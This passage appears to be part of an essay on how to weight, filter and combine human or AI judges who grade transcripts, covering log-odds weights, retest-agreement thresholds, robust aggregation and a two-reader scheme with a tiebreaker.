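weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A juror who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If all errors were random lapses, equally likely on every transcript, retest agreement would be enough to calculate how often a juror is right. But that calculation would give perfect accuracy, and so infinite weight, to a juror who repeated every verdict, even if they were wrong both times on a quarter of the transcripts.

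Statistical methods that discount unusual judges don't solve this either. *RoPoLL* combines the scores of AI judges in a way that tolerates corruption of up to half of the panel. But when most of the panel shares an error, such methods discount the judge who gets the question right.

Filtering judges also needs more data than it might seem to. If a judge must repeat at least 14 of 20 verdicts to stay on the panel, about 9% of judges whose true retest agreement is 80% would fail, and a quarter of those whose true agreement is 60% would pass.

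Another possibility is to favour judges who notice manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used the persuasive tactic voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The difference therefore doesn't show that noticing the tactic protected them.

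Looking for unreliable verdicts may work better than looking for unreliable judges, especially if flips cluster on particular transcripts as they did on particular fingerprints. Two people could read each transcript, with a third joining only when they disagree. If all three are 84% accurate and their errors are independent, this gives the same 93% accuracy as taking the majority verdict when all three read every transcript, but it needs only 2.27 readings per transcript on average. The first two readers' disagreements also show which transcripts may deserve an expert's time.

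If both readers make the same error, they will not disagree, so experimenters would still have to mix in questions with known answers. These would expose a judge who is consistently wrong, provided the errors also occur on questions of that kind.
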